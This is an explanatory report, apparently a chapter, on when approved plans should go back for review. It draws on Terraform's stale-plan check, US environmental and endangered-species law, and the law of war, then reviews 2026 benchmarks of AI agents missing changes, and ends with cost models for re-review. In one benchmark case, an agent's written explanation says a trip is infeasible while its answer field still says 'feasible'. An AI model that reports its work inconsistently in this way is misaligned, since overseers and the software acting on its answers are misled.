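### Terraform's check on saved plans

Terraform, the infrastructure program involved in Grigorev's accident, has a closer equivalent of an approved plan. HashiCorp, which makes Terraform, explains in *terraform plan command* that the program normally reads the real infrastructure, updates its record (the state), compares that record with the configuration the engineer wants, and lists the actions needed to make the two match. The engineer can save the list to a file for review and apply it later. Terraform then carries out the listed actions without asking for confirmation,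 even if they delete things. According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, Terraform treats passing it the file as approval.

Before running a saved plan, Terraform tests whether the state has changed. A forum user called apparentlymart explains how in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*. Every snapshot of the state carries a *lineage*, an identifier chosen once for a whole series of snapshots, and a *serial*, a whole number that rises with each new snapshot. The plan file stores both values from the snapshot the plan was made from. Terraform proceeds only if

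lineage(plan) = lineage(latest state) and serial(plan) = serial(latest state)

If an engineer saves a plan when the state's serial number is 41 and a colleague then applies a different plan, the serial number rises to 42 and Terraform rejects the first plan as stale. None of the plan's actions run, and the engineer has to make a new plan.

This check would probably have protected Grigorev's database if the agent had used a saved plan. Terraform had started a new state when it began building the duplicates, so a plan to delete them would have carried the new state's lineage. After the agent swapped in the old state file, the plan's lineage would no longer have matched the state's.

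The comparison ignores what changed. In another thread, *Showing what has changed on stale plan*, a user asked why Terraform had rejected a plan that was a couple of days old. The answer was that the test is low-level and can fail when nothing meaningful has changed, for example because someone told Terraform to stop tracking an object. Terraform has no command for comparing two plans, so the user had to make a new one and compare the printed versions. False alarms are also more common when several plans are waiting, because applying one invalidates every other plan made from the same state. HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* therefore recommends allowing only one outstanding plan at a time.

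According to the same guide, Terraform also reports an error if anyone upgrades it, or the plugins it uses to control cloud services, between planning and applying. This check catches one kind of change in how actions work.

A more serious weakness is that Terraform doesn't reread the real infrastructure before it applies a saved plan. HashiCorp's tutorial *Apply Terraform configuration* demonstrates this by having the reader save a plan to put a file in a storage bucket, delete the bucket with a different tool, and then apply the plan. The state still lists the bucket, so the plan passes the check and fails only at the upload. If a longer plan failed partway, Terraform would not undo the steps it had completed.

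That failure is at least visible, but *terraform apply when external change happens* (2021) tests a case in which everything appears to succeed. The writer saved a plan to change a rented server from size "micro" to "medium", changed the server to "small" with another tool, and then applied the plan. Terraform made it "medium" without a warning. The writer was relieved because this was the intended result, but a colleague who had chosen "small" for a good reason might not have been.

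In the data migration, Terraform's state would normally list the old store but not the records in it. Wednesday's late batch would not change the state's serial number, so Terraform would still accept a saved plan to delete the store.

Engineers can also apply a configuration without a saved plan. Terraform then rereads the infrastructure, makes a new plan and asks for approval. The new plan is current, but it may differ from the one a colleague reviewed earlier, and if the engineer has turned off the approval prompt, nobody reviews the new one. A cautious team could save a plan, have someone approve it, and make a second plan just before applying the first to check that the two match. HashiCorp advises teams to approve plans promptly and to prevent anyone from changing the infrastructure by other means.

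### Environmental review in the United States

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to study the effects of their major projects in an environmental impact statement, but it does not require them to choose the least harmful option. Large projects can take decades, and the Act does not expressly address what an agency should do if it learns something new after finishing the statement.

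The U.S. Supreme Court dealt with this question in *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989). The Army Corps of Engineers had completed an impact statement for the Elk Creek Dam in Oregon in 1971 and a supplement in 1980. The supplement predicted no major effect on fish production, though muddier water might sometimes impair fishing. In 1985, four non-profit groups sued to stop construction, citing two later documents. One was a memorandum in which two state biologists suggested the dam would harm fishing downstream. The other was a set of soil maps that could be read as implying that the water would be muddier than the Corps had predicted.

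The Court held that agencies do sometimes have a duty to supplement. It would make little sense, in the Court's view, for an agency to look carefully at a project's effects and then put its blinders back on because the project had received initial approval. An agency must prepare a supplement if two conditions hold:

1. Major federal action remains to be taken.
2. The new information is enough to show that this remaining action will affect the environment in a significant way, or to a significant extent, that the agency has not already considered.

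The first condition limits the duty to what is still to come. The second exists because agencies could never finish anything if every new fact reopened the statement. The Court observed that they would always be waiting for updated information, which would be out of date by the time they decided.

The judges ruled unanimously against the groups. The Corps had hired two independent experts, who found significant fault with the study behind the memorandum. It had also explained in a formal report why no supplement was necessary. Judges should set aside such a decision only if it is "arbitrary or capricious", although they must still check that the agency reasoned about the new information. In practice, this gives agencies a lot of discretion. Smith (2014) notes in *Acting with no regret* that courts have found even information about terrorist attacks and nuclear accidents insignificant.

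So the body that wants to finish the project also decides whether new facts are serious enough to reopen it, much like an executor judging its own repairs. Outsiders provide a partial check by presenting new facts and going to court, but they may do so late. The Corps apparently received the biologists' memorandum only after the groups had sued. Construction also does not stop automatically during the dispute. The trial court refused to halt the dam, which was about a third complete when the Supreme Court ruled.

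If the soil maps mattered, it was because they showed something that had been true all along, as with the table missing from Monday's inventory in the migration. They did not describe any change in conditions since 1980. The duty to supplement covers "new circumstances or information", so an agency doesn't have to decide which one it has before it reviews the statement.

That phrase comes from a regulation quoted in *Marsh*. The regulation required a supplement when the agency made substantial changes to the project (roughly, a loss of plan closeness) or when there were significant new circumstances or information (roughly, a loss of situational closeness). It is no longer in force. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that wrote it, published an interim rule in February 2025 removing all its NEPA regulations. *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing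 Regulations* (2026) made the removal final in January 2026. The Corps issued an interim rule in July 2025 to remove its own version, which *Marsh* also quoted.

The duty to supplement probably survives, because the Court derived it from the purpose of the Act, using the regulations only as support, and the Act still requires impact statements. But the Council's definition of "significant", including its ten factors for judging the severity of an effect, is gone along with the rest of its regulations. Details now depend on each agency's own procedures. Venable (2026), a law firm, points out that many of these are nonbinding guidance, which a new administration can change more easily. The Department of the Interior, for example, rescinded over 80% of its NEPA regulations in February 2026 and moved its policies to a handbook, as the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major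 Rescission of NEPA Regulations* (2026) reports. In a separate case in May 2025, the Supreme Court told lower courts to give agencies substantial deference in this area, which makes it harder for an outsider to force a supplement. A dam can take longer to build than these rules last, so the rule for reopening a plan may itself change after the plan is approved.

In June 2023, Congress added a time-based rule for *programmatic* reviews, which assess a whole programme, such as energy development across a region, so that agencies can reuse the analysis when they review individual projects. Under section 4336b of the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, an agency can reuse the analysis for five years without checking it again, unless there are substantial new circumstances or information about the significance of adverse effects. After five years, the agency must re-evaluate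 the analysis and any assumption behind it before using it again.

A programmatic review does not expire after five years. Until then, an agency can keep reusing it unless someone identifies an important change. Afterwards, the agency has to check the review even if nobody has noticed a change, which gives it a chance to catch slow drift. The rule covers only programmatic reviews that were open to challenge in court, so it puts no five-year limit on the approval of a single dam.

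### Reopening a consultation about protected species

The Endangered Species Act has a more specific list. A federal agency whose project may affect a protected species must consult one of the two government wildlife services. A 1986 regulation, 50 CFR 402.16, requires the agency to reopen the consultation if it still has some control over the project and any of four things happens.

| Trigger | What has changed |
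| --- | --- |
| The project harms more of a species than the consultation allowed for | The results so far |
| New information reveals effects on a species or its habitat that the consultation did not consider | What people know, or the facts |
| The agency modifies the project in a way that has such effects | The plan |
| The government protects another species or habitat that the project may affect | The rules |

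The first trigger is often a numerical limit. If the consultation allowed for the deaths of ten turtles, the eleventh reopens it, whether or not anyone considers one more death significant. The last trigger can apply even when neither the project nor the wildlife has changed. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished dam in Tennessee to protect the snail darter, a small fish that a biologist had found in the river after construction began.

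During a reopened consultation, the agency may not make any irreversible commitment that would rule out less harmful alternatives. Other work can continue. A similar rule for the data migration would let the executor keep copying and checking while the approver considered the late batch, but not start the deletion.

### The duty to call off an attack

Decisions about code, infrastructure and construction can usually wait, but armed forces often have much less time. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, has a rule for attacks that someone has already approved. Under Article 57(2)(b), the attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that

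- the target is not a military one,
- the target has special protection, as a hospital does, or
- the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

Suppose a commander approves an air strike on an ammunition depot. When the aircraft arrives, the crew sees that families have put up tents beside the depot. The order, the target and the weapon have not changed, but the crew can no longer simply carry on.

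The preceding paragraph of the article is addressed to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The duty to cancel or suspend is not addressed to anyone in particular, but according to the commentary published by the International Committee of the Red Cross, it falls above all on those who carry out the attack. This makes sense because they are likely to see the new facts first. Unlike the GitHub and Terraform rules, this one gives the executor its own duty, so the commander's approval does not excuse the crew for ignoring what they can see.

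However, the executor may lack the information to apply the third condition. A crew can count tents, but judging whether the harm is excessive also requires knowing how much the depot matters, and perhaps only the commander knows that. Because the rule allows suspending the attack as well as cancelling it, the crew can hold off, report what it has seen, and leave the commander to weigh the harm against the reasons for the strike. A crew that sees that the building is a hospital doesn't need to consult the commander before stopping.

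The phrase "becomes apparent" also limits the duty. The clause does not specify how hard the crew must look, though the same article requires constant care to spare civilians. An attacker may also learn the truth only after it can no longer recall a missile. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Red Cross considers the duty part of customary law, which binds all states. Its wording of the rule requires doing everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack.

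### How the rules compare

The last column of the table applies each rule by analogy to the late batch in the data migration.

| Rule | What reopens the plan | Who must notice | What happens meanwhile | The late batch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub, dismissal of approvals | Mainly a change in the diff | The software | The merge waits | Missed, since nobody edited the plan |
| GitHub, up-to-date branches | Any change to the main branch | The software | The merge waits for new tests | Caught, if the tests compare the two stores again |
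| Terraform | Any new snapshot of the state | The software | The plan cannot run | Missed, since the state does not list records |
| Environmental supplement | Significant new circumstances or information | The agency, or outsiders who may sue | Work can continue unless a court stops it | Caught if someone reports it, perhaps after the deletion |
| Programmatic review | Substantial news, or five years | The agency | The agency cannot reuse the old analysis until it has checked it | Caught only if someone reports it, since two days is far less than five years |
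| Protected species | Any of four listed events | The agency | No irreversible commitments | The deletion waits, if the agency recognises a trigger |
| Attack | Facts that would make the attack unlawful | Those carrying it out | The attack stops | The executor must stop, if it sees the records |

GitHub and Terraform can react to any change in what they compare because running tests or making a new plan often takes only minutes. An impact statement can take years, so redoing it after every change would prevent dams from ever being finished, as the Supreme Court has recognized. The law of war also disregards minor changes, but it requires an attack to stop immediately once a serious change is apparent, because the people killed in a mistaken attack cannot be brought back.

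Only the programmatic rule triggers a review after a set time. The others trigger one when a particular event occurs, which works well if software is monitoring for the event and less well if an agency has to recognise bad news about its own project. A scheduled review happens even when nobody has been paying attention, but it comes too late for a change that does its damage the day it occurs.

The executor cannot argue its way past an automatic refusal, at least without an administrator's help. But automatic refusal cannot respond to anything outside the record, as the deleted bucket shows. People applying a standard like "significant" can consider a fact that nobody thought to record, but they may have strong reasons to find it insignificant. A company running the migration could use both. Software would block the deletion whenever either store had changed since the check, and a person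 other than the executor would decide whether the change mattered.

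## How well current AI agents notice that a plan no longer fits

An AI executor, like the crew of an attacking aircraft, is often the first to learn new facts. Whether a company could rely on it to respond depends on how often it notices a change and what it does next. *LiveGeo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI models on both.

### Simulated cities that keep changing

The researchers built a simulation of six real cities, including London, Shanghai and Cape Town, with 1,376 places and about 107,000 stored routes. The streets and buildings stay fixed, while traffic, weather, opening hours and local events change on a schedule that the agent cannot influence. The agent has to open the right app, such as the map, the city news or its messages, to find out about a change.

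Each of 149 tasks has a still version and a changing version, which share the same request and starting facts. A typical task is to find a restaurant for a group or to check whether someone can make a journey in time. In the changing version, the agent submits a first plan and chooses when to look again. The clock then jumps to that time and the scheduled changes take effect. The agent can query the apps again and revise its plan before giving a final answer.

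The tasks contain 309 relevant changes. In 188 of them, the user or another participant changes a requirement, for example by dropping a request for vegetarian food. The test covers changes in aims at least as much as events such as road and restaurant closures.

The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed. The third column gives results when only the changes relevant to the task occur, and the last column gives results when unrelated events also happen in the city.

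| Model | Still world | Relevant changes only | Unrelated changes too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 26.2 | 14.1 | 13.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.8 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.8 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 21.5 | 4.7 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 21.5 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Vision-Exp | 18.1 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| Grok 4.5 | 14.8 | 10.1 | 6.7 |
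| Kimi K3 | 6.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Mean | 19.1 | 5.7 | 4.0 |

Agents' success when the facts stayed the same was a poor predictor of their success when relevant facts changed. Sonnet 5 lost almost nine-tenths of its successes, while Grok 4.5, which started much lower, lost about a third. The differences among the lowest scores mean little, since 1.3% of 149 tasks is only two tasks.

The two versions also have different passing requirements. In the changing world, the agent must reach the right decision and copy out every relevant notice word for word, which most tasks in the still world don't require. The copying requirement explains only part of the drop, at least for Gemini 3.7 Flash. That model made the right final decision in 17.4% of tasks with relevant changes, still well below its 26.2% in the still world. The requirement may have lowered the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8-Max more,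 because they were better at deciding than at reporting.

### Where the runs go wrong

Zhou and colleagues compared the time of each query with the times at which facts changed, in 4,023 runs for each kind of changing world. Depending on the model, agents made between 72% and 95% of their queries in the first third of the time available. Gemini 3.7 Flash made about three times as many queries per task as GPT-5.6 Sol (25.9 compared with 8.6), but both made over 80% of them early. On average, runs found fewer than 30% of the relevant changes, regardless of how many queries they made. Models that made a larger share of their queries late tended to succeed more often, though a correlation across nine models is weak evidence that late querying was the reason.

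The next table follows the runs from looking to deciding.

| Share of runs (%) | Relevant changes only | Unrelated changes too |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queried the affected fact after it changed, among runs that reached a change | 20.6 | 18.0 |
| Saw every relevant change, among all runs | 14.1 | 11.8 |
| Reported the changes correctly, among runs that saw them all | 76.7 | 73.9 |
| Decided correctly, among runs that saw them all | 43.1 | 39.9 |
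| Did both, among runs that saw them all | 40.3 | 35.3 |

When agents had looked up the affected information before it changed, they looked again in about two-thirds of runs. That is higher than the one-fifth in the top row. The gap suggests that many agents missed changes to things they had never looked up, such as a message from one of the diners.

With relevant changes only, agents noticed every change in 14.1% of runs, and in 40.3% of those they went on to report and decide correctly, giving a mean success rate of 5.7%. The runs in which agents found every change unaided probably came disproportionately from better models and easier tasks, so we can't conclude that agents would succeed 40% of the time if someone told them about every change.

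Zhou and colleagues tested this by giving three of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, every relevant update as it happened.

| Condition | Mean success of the three models (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Still world | 21.9 |
| Changing world, updates supplied | 16.3 |
| Changing world, agent must find the updates | 7.2 |
| The same, with unrelated changes too | 5.4 |

The models scored 14.7 points lower when the world changed in relevant ways than when it stayed still, and they regained 9.1 of those points when the researchers supplied the updates. Finding the changes was therefore the larger problem for these models, but not the only one. The loss from having to find the updates varied considerably between models. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 75% of the successes it had when given the updates, and Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 38%.

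The remaining 5.6 points probably understate how much trouble the models had using updates. Of the tasks a model had solved when the facts stayed the same, it failed at least two-thirds once the facts changed, even with the updates supplied, and it failed all of them in the group with the most changes. More than half of the successes with updates must therefore have come from tasks the same model had failed when the facts stayed the same. Some changes presumably make a task easier, for example by removing a requirement.

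### A dinner for eight

In one London task, Claude Opus 5 had to arrange a dinner for eight people on low budgets, including Priya, who needed vegetarian food. At 11:14 on the simulated clock, it looked up a restaurant called The Buttery, which was cheap, served vegetarian dishes and could seat eight. It submitted The Buttery as its first plan and let the clock run to 12:30.

At 11:22, The Buttery closed for a private function. At 11:38, Priya dropped the vegetarian requirement. By 12:30, the right answer was another restaurant, Bill's, but the agent submitted The Buttery as its final answer without opening any apps. It explained that Bill's was unsuitable because it had no vegetarian food.

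The final plan was the same as the first, so plan closeness was perfect. However, one of the two changes had made the plan impossible, and the other had made a rejected option acceptable. The agent would have had to check two different apps to learn of both.

Grok 4.5 did look again in the same task, and it found the closure notice. It switched to Flat Iron, whose listing gave a maximum party of seven. The booking tool accepted a party of eight, and Grok went ahead despite the listed limit. The simulation had supplied contradictory information about Flat Iron, so this failure was not entirely the model's. Grok also never saw Priya's message.

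In another task, Opus 5 found the change and understood it, but still gave the old answer. It had to judge whether a traveller could make two drives and attend a 20-minute meeting within 56 minutes. It first estimated 18 + 20 + 12 = 50 minutes. It then found a report of a collision that added 12 minutes to the first drive, and correctly calculated a new total of 62 minutes. It wrote in its explanation that the trip could not be completed in time, but left the answer field set to "feasible". Software acting on that answer would have sent the traveller anyway, even though a person reading the explanation would have thought the agent had adapted.

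An agent can also overestimate how much a change affects its plan. Qwen3.8-Max read that police had closed part of a street in Cape Town and that the affected area had a radius of 500 metres. It ruled out a restaurant 866 metres from the centre of that area because the restaurant and the closure were in the same district.

Zhou and colleagues attributed 79.4% of the failures in the changing world mainly to not monitoring for changes. Each failed run received only one label, so a run that missed a change might also have gone wrong later. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the labels and Claude Opus 5 reviewed them, although both were among the models tested. Human reviewers then checked the results.

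### How far the results reach

Even the best model failed almost three-quarters of these tasks when nothing changed, so LiveGeo is little evidence of how agents would behave on work they do well. All the tasks involve places and journeys. Since the tests, several companies have released stronger models, which may check more often.

The agents in LiveGeo also had no approver. Each wrote its own plan and could change it. An agent carrying out somebody else's approved plan might check less, because it assumes the approver already checked, or it might be more cautious, because it has someone to ask. The LiveGeo results can't show which is more likely.

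### When the agent can clearly do the task

In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem of low baseline scores. They use office tasks in which a value changes after the software has shown it to the agent and before the agent acts on it. Before running any model, they check that the change happens at the right moment and that the task is still solvable afterwards. They then vary only what the agent sees just before its final action.

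In one task, the agent books a clinic appointment, and the location of the session changes once it has started booking. In the other, it approves insurance claims, and the limit on payments changes. The right amount is

approved = min(claimed − deductible, current limit)

so for a claim of $900 with a deductible of $100, a fall in the limit from $1,000 to $600 reduces the correct payment from $800 to $600. The original page, with the new value on it, remains available throughout.

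| Task and model | Nothing extra shown | Reminder and link to the source | Current value shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 0/16 | 2/16 | 15/16 |
| Insurance, Claude Opus 5 | 10/10 | Not tested | 10/10 |
| Insurance, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1/10 | Not tested | 9/10 |
| Insurance, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0/10 | Not tested | 5/10 |

Opus 5 could book the right appointment when it had the current location, so a lack of booking skill doesn't explain its 16 failures without it. More surprisingly, the reminder helped in only two cases, even though it identified the session and linked to the page with the answer. Following the link used up some of the agent's limited number of actions, so showing the current location directly may have helped partly by saving those actions.

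The same model rechecked the insurance policy without prompting and got every claim right. One possible reason is that the claims instructions mention the policy in force at the time of approval, while the clinic instructions contain nothing similar. The researchers note this difference but did not test it separately. If it is the reason, naming a fact in the plan could make an executor much more likely to check that fact.

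The samples are small and come from one artificial workplace, with one run of each case under each condition. The benefit of showing Opus 5 the location remained statistically significant after Kadu and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. The benefit for Sonnet 5 was significant in the test they had planned, but not after the correction.

### Seeing a change without using it

Information often affects agents more when someone gives it to them directly than when they come across it themselves. *Experience Rot* (2026) describes earlier work in which agents rarely acted on useful information they found in their environment. When the researchers put the same information in the task instructions, the success rate rose from about 56% to 76%.

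But an agent can fail to act on updated information even when that information is visible. The *STALE* prototype described earlier was much better at recognising a changed fact than at applying it, and Sun and He report that the updated evidence was visible in 67.8% of the cases where the prototype failed to adapt.

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) examines 100 cases in a simulated household in which an agent ignored what it had just observed. The researchers tested what the agent believed before it acted, after it acted but before it saw the result, and after it saw the result. The agents formed a belief about the outcome as soon as they had acted, and did not change it when they saw a result that contradicted it. In the data migration, an executor with this fault might start the copy, assume it had worked and carry on past an error message. Because the researchers selected cases in which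 agents ignored their observations, the results do not show how common this is.

Some changes are hard to miss because they stop the plan from working. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 227 tasks in which a change partway through makes the original plan fail, for instance by making a tool return an error. The agent must find another way or, in some tasks, recognise that none exists and tell the user. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 35.39% of them. Agents acted on outdated facts, mistook the cause of the disruption, or adapted and then failed to check that the new plan had worked. These models are older than LiveGeo's, but the result suggests that recovering from a change is difficult even when the agent has good reason to know that something is wrong, which an executor would not have with the late batch in the migration.

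Changes in how things work may be even harder to notice. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), agents explore an environment and describe which factors affect the results. In 36.3% of the relevant episodes, they gave identical descriptions before and after a change. The figure was 65.6% for GPT-6-Luna, even though it belongs to a newer generation than LiveGeo's GPT-5.6 Sol.

One response is to have a separate model detect when a plan has gone stale. In *SyncPlan* (You, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes plans for teams of game characters, and a small second model estimates whether the team needs a new plan. The small model receives the objects that the planned actions refer to, their current state and what has changed about them. In three changing versions of the cooking game Overcooked, the system completed 88% to 100% of tasks, compared with 72% to 96% for the best earlier system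 based on language models. The researchers had also trained the planner and given it explicit instructions for making characters wait for one another, so the detector may account for only part of the improvement.

### What an executor's silence is worth

Suppose the approver of the migration thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody has written to the old store since Monday. The executor reaches step 4 without reporting anything. How much this should reassure the approver depends on how often the executor would report such a change if there were one. If p is the original chance of a change, r is the chance that the executor would report it, and the executor never raises a false alarm, the chance of a change after hearing nothing is

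p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)

| Chance that the executor reports a real change | Chance of a change after silence |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 8.2% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |

The top row uses roughly the share of LiveGeo runs that queried an affected fact after it changed. This is generous as a reporting rate, because an agent can query a fact and still not report the change, but an executor working on databases could do much better or worse than one choosing restaurants. At the top row's rate, hearing nothing from the executor barely changes the approver's estimate.

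The approver can learn more from a log of what the executor checked and when. If the executor compared the two stores just before the deletion and found no difference, its silence is good evidence that no late records have arrived. If the log shows only Monday's check, the executor's silence on Wednesday is very weak evidence. If the executor reports the late batch, the approver still has to confirm that it has stopped the deletion, since an agent can describe a change correctly and then carry on with the original plan.

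## When an unchanged plan should go back for review

Since an executor's silence is weak evidence, an approver needs another way to learn that a plan is out of date. *Re-review* means sending a plan back to the approver, whether or not it has changed. Systems that only compare versions of a plan never trigger re-review of an unchanged plan, because its distance from the approved plan is zero. A rule for re-review needs some other input, such as the date, the state of the databases or a concern the executor has raised.

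The rule also has to leave most plans alone, or nobody would finish anything.

### Plans that resist reconsideration

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) argues that plans are useful partly because they reduce how much an agent has to think. Thinking takes time, and the world can change while the agent thinks. In the paper's design for an artificial agent, a filter discards new options that conflict with the agent's existing plans. A *filter override* lists the conditions under which the agent considers a conflicting option anyway. The agent then weighs the option against the plan and may still keep the plan.

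"Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning" calls an agent cautious when the override makes it reconsider its plan and bold when it doesn't, and either can be a mistake. In the paper's example, an imaginary robot called Rosie sets off to repair a computer display with a replacement tube. If Rosie finds the contrast turned off, reconsidering is worthwhile, because turning it up is much cheaper than fitting a tube. If Rosie finds that the old tube is repairable, working out whether to repair or replace it may take more effort than the better option saves. The designer decides how sensitive the override is. A less sensitive override leads to less wasted deliberation in cases like the repairable tube, but it is more likely to miss useful changes like turning up the contrast.

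Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, adds that the override has to take less effort than the deliberation it starts, since otherwise the agent might as well deliberate every time. The override will therefore sometimes be wrong, because if it always predicted the outcome, the agent would have no need to deliberate. Cariani suggests reconsidering whenever a conflicting option is valuable enough in a respect the agent can assess with almost no effort. The same reasoning applies to approvals. A review takes up the time of someone whose time is valuable, so the test that triggers it should be quick, and the approver has to accept some errors.

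In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) compared bold agents, which finished their current plan before reconsidering, with cautious agents, which reconsidered at every opportunity. They tested both in the Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and disappear and an agent scores points by filling them. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones spent time rethinking plans that were still good. Cautious agents tended to do better when the world changed quickly, because bold ones kept heading for holes that had disappeared.

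Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* extended the experiment to 14 levels of commitment and 11 speeds of change, and did not find this reversal. The most committed agent beat the least committed one at every speed, although the gap could have been due to chance at the slowest and fastest speeds. Its advantage grew and then shrank as the world sped up. Pollack's explanation is that a faster world offers more options to waste time on, but also increases the loss from each missed opportunity.

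How often to reconsider a plan depends largely on how much effort reconsidering takes. *PilotRL* (2025) reports that when a language-model agent in a simple simulated world updated its plan every five steps instead of every step, its success rate fell by about 15% and it took more steps to finish. In all these experiments, the agent approved its own plans and mistakes had minor consequences, so the results don't show how often a company should check before deleting a database.

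### Five triggers

| Trigger for re-review | What it misses | Its false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An expiry time | Any change that does its damage before the time is up | Every expiry when nothing relevant has happened |
| Any change at all | Changes to facts that nobody records | Almost every alarm, such as one for each laptop update |
| A change in a listed condition | Facts that nobody thought to list | Harmless changes to listed facts, such as a corrected spelling |
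| A check just before each irreversible step | Damage from earlier steps, such as overspending, and anything the check does not test | Few if it tests the approved property itself, but many if it always asks a person |
| The executor's own doubt | Changes the executor does not look for or does not understand | Changes whose effects the executor overestimates |

Some systems combine an expiry time with a count of changes. *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (2025) describes an agent that uses the time elapsed, its own movement, and changes in objects and hazards to score how stale its plan is. It replans when the score reaches a threshold. Many trivial changes can outweigh a single important one, as with any count of changed facts.

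The executor's doubt is most useful when something visibly goes wrong. The agent in *PreFlect* (2026) can replan whenever progress stalls or the plan proves infeasible. The late batch in the data migration would cause neither problem, because every step can still run.

Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, compared several triggers. Their language-model agent cooked in a simulated kitchen with a partner that could switch tasks without warning. The agent estimated what the partner was doing and chose its own task to fit. The researchers preferred a trigger that fired when the partner did something very unlikely under that estimate, but only if the estimate had been stable and confident. The table gives the results for one kitchen layout, with partners that favoured plating and washing.

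| What made the agent replan | Mean score | Replans per game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten steps had passed | 1,490 | 43 |
| The partner finished a task or held a relevant item | 1,510 | 169 |
| A separate language model advised it | 1,480 | 119 |
| The partner contradicted the agent's assumption | 1,533 | 2 |

The scores varied so much between games that these differences in score mean little, but the difference in the number of replans is very large. With partners that favoured chopping and cooking, however, replanning every ten steps scored 515, compared with 337 for the contradiction trigger. A company could let a model replan 169 times, but it could hardly send 169 requests to a person. For approvals, the experiment supports listing the assumptions behind a plan and watching for events that contradict them, instead of watching for events in general.

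### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that an approved property has lapsed, L the loss if the plan goes ahead anyway, and c the cost of a review. A review is worth its cost when

p × L > c

Suppose losing the late records would cost the company $200,000 and a review costs $400. The threshold for review is then 400/200,000 = 0.2%, or 1 in 500. This figure relies on several assumptions and changes if they fail.

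| Assumption | How it might fail | New threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The review finds every lapse | The reviewer notices only one lapse in four | 0.8% |
| A review that finds a lapse prevents the whole loss | It comes in time to prevent only half the loss | 0.4% |
| The review costs $400 in total | It also delays the project for two days, at $300 a day | 0.5% |
| Only the average loss matters | Losing $200,000 would bankrupt the company | Below 0.2% |

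The formula also assumes somebody can estimate p. Few people could tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.3% chance by judgement alone, so with this much at stake the approver should assume a review is due unless something has specifically ruled out a lapse.

A cheap automatic test can often do that. Suppose the executor can compare the two stores' lists of record numbers and modification dates for $1. If there is a 5% chance of a mismatch, testing every time and calling the reviewer only after a mismatch costs $1 + 0.05 × $400 = $21 on average, compared with $400 for calling the reviewer every time.

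### How long an approval stays good

If relevant changes arrive at random at a steady rate of λ a day, the chance that at least one has arrived after t days is

1 − e^(−λt)

With λ = 0.02, or one relevant change every 50 days on average, the chance reaches a given level after the following times.

| Chance that a change has overtaken the approval | Time since approval |
| --- | --- |
| 0.2% | 2.4 hours |
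| 1% | 12 hours |
| 5% | 2.6 days |
| 50% | 35 days |

A 5% limit is too loose for the migration. After 2.6 days, the expected loss is 5% of $200,000, or $10,000, which is 25 times the cost of a review. That limit would suit a plan that could lose about $8,000. At the 0.2% threshold, the migration's approval would expire after 2.4 hours.

The calculation counts every relevant change as a lapse. A relevant change is one that *can* alter an approved property, and perhaps only one in ten does. The rate of lapses would then be 0.002 a day, and the chance that the approval has lapsed would reach 5% after about 26 days.

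Changes may also follow a schedule. Suppose the approver gives permission at 9 a.m. on Monday and the other team writes its batch at noon every Wednesday. A 2.6-day approval expires late on Wednesday night, so the executor could delete the new records that afternoon while the approval is still valid. An expiry at 11 a.m. on Wednesday would prevent this, but only someone who knew the other team's schedule would choose it.

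The rate of relevant changes is usually a guess. If a company has seen one relevant change in 50 days, its best estimate is 0.02 a day, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0005 to 0.11. The time until the chance of a relevant change reaches 5% could then be anything from 11 hours to 101 days. An expiry time therefore works best as a backstop for changes the other triggers miss.

### Which facts to check, and when

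Boutilier treats monitoring as a series of decisions. Before each step, an agent decides which of the remaining preconditions to check, and then whether to continue with the plan or switch to the best alternative. To choose well, it needs four things:

- the chance that each precondition will fail
- the cost of attempting a step whose precondition has failed
- the value of the best alternative at each point in the plan
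- the accuracy of each check

If a perfectly accurate check reveals a failure, its value is the difference between switching to the best alternative now and carrying on until the step fails. In one of Boutilier's test problems, completing a three-step plan is worth 20 points. The best alternative is worth 12 before step 1, 8 before step 2 and 4 before step 3. Attempting step 3 after its precondition has failed leaves the agent with 2. Knowing about that failure is therefore worth 12 − 2 = 10 points before step 1 but only 4 − 2 = 2 before step 3. Since a check deducts 0.7 points, a single perfect check is worthwhile before step 1 if the chance of failure is above 7%, and before step 3 only if it is above 35%.

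An early check cannot reveal a later failure, so the best time to check depends on how quickly the alternatives get worse. In the migration, copying the missing records works about as well just before the deletion as it does two days earlier, so comparing the stores can wait until then. But someone should check the prices against the cost limit before step 1, because by step 3 the company has already spent $400.

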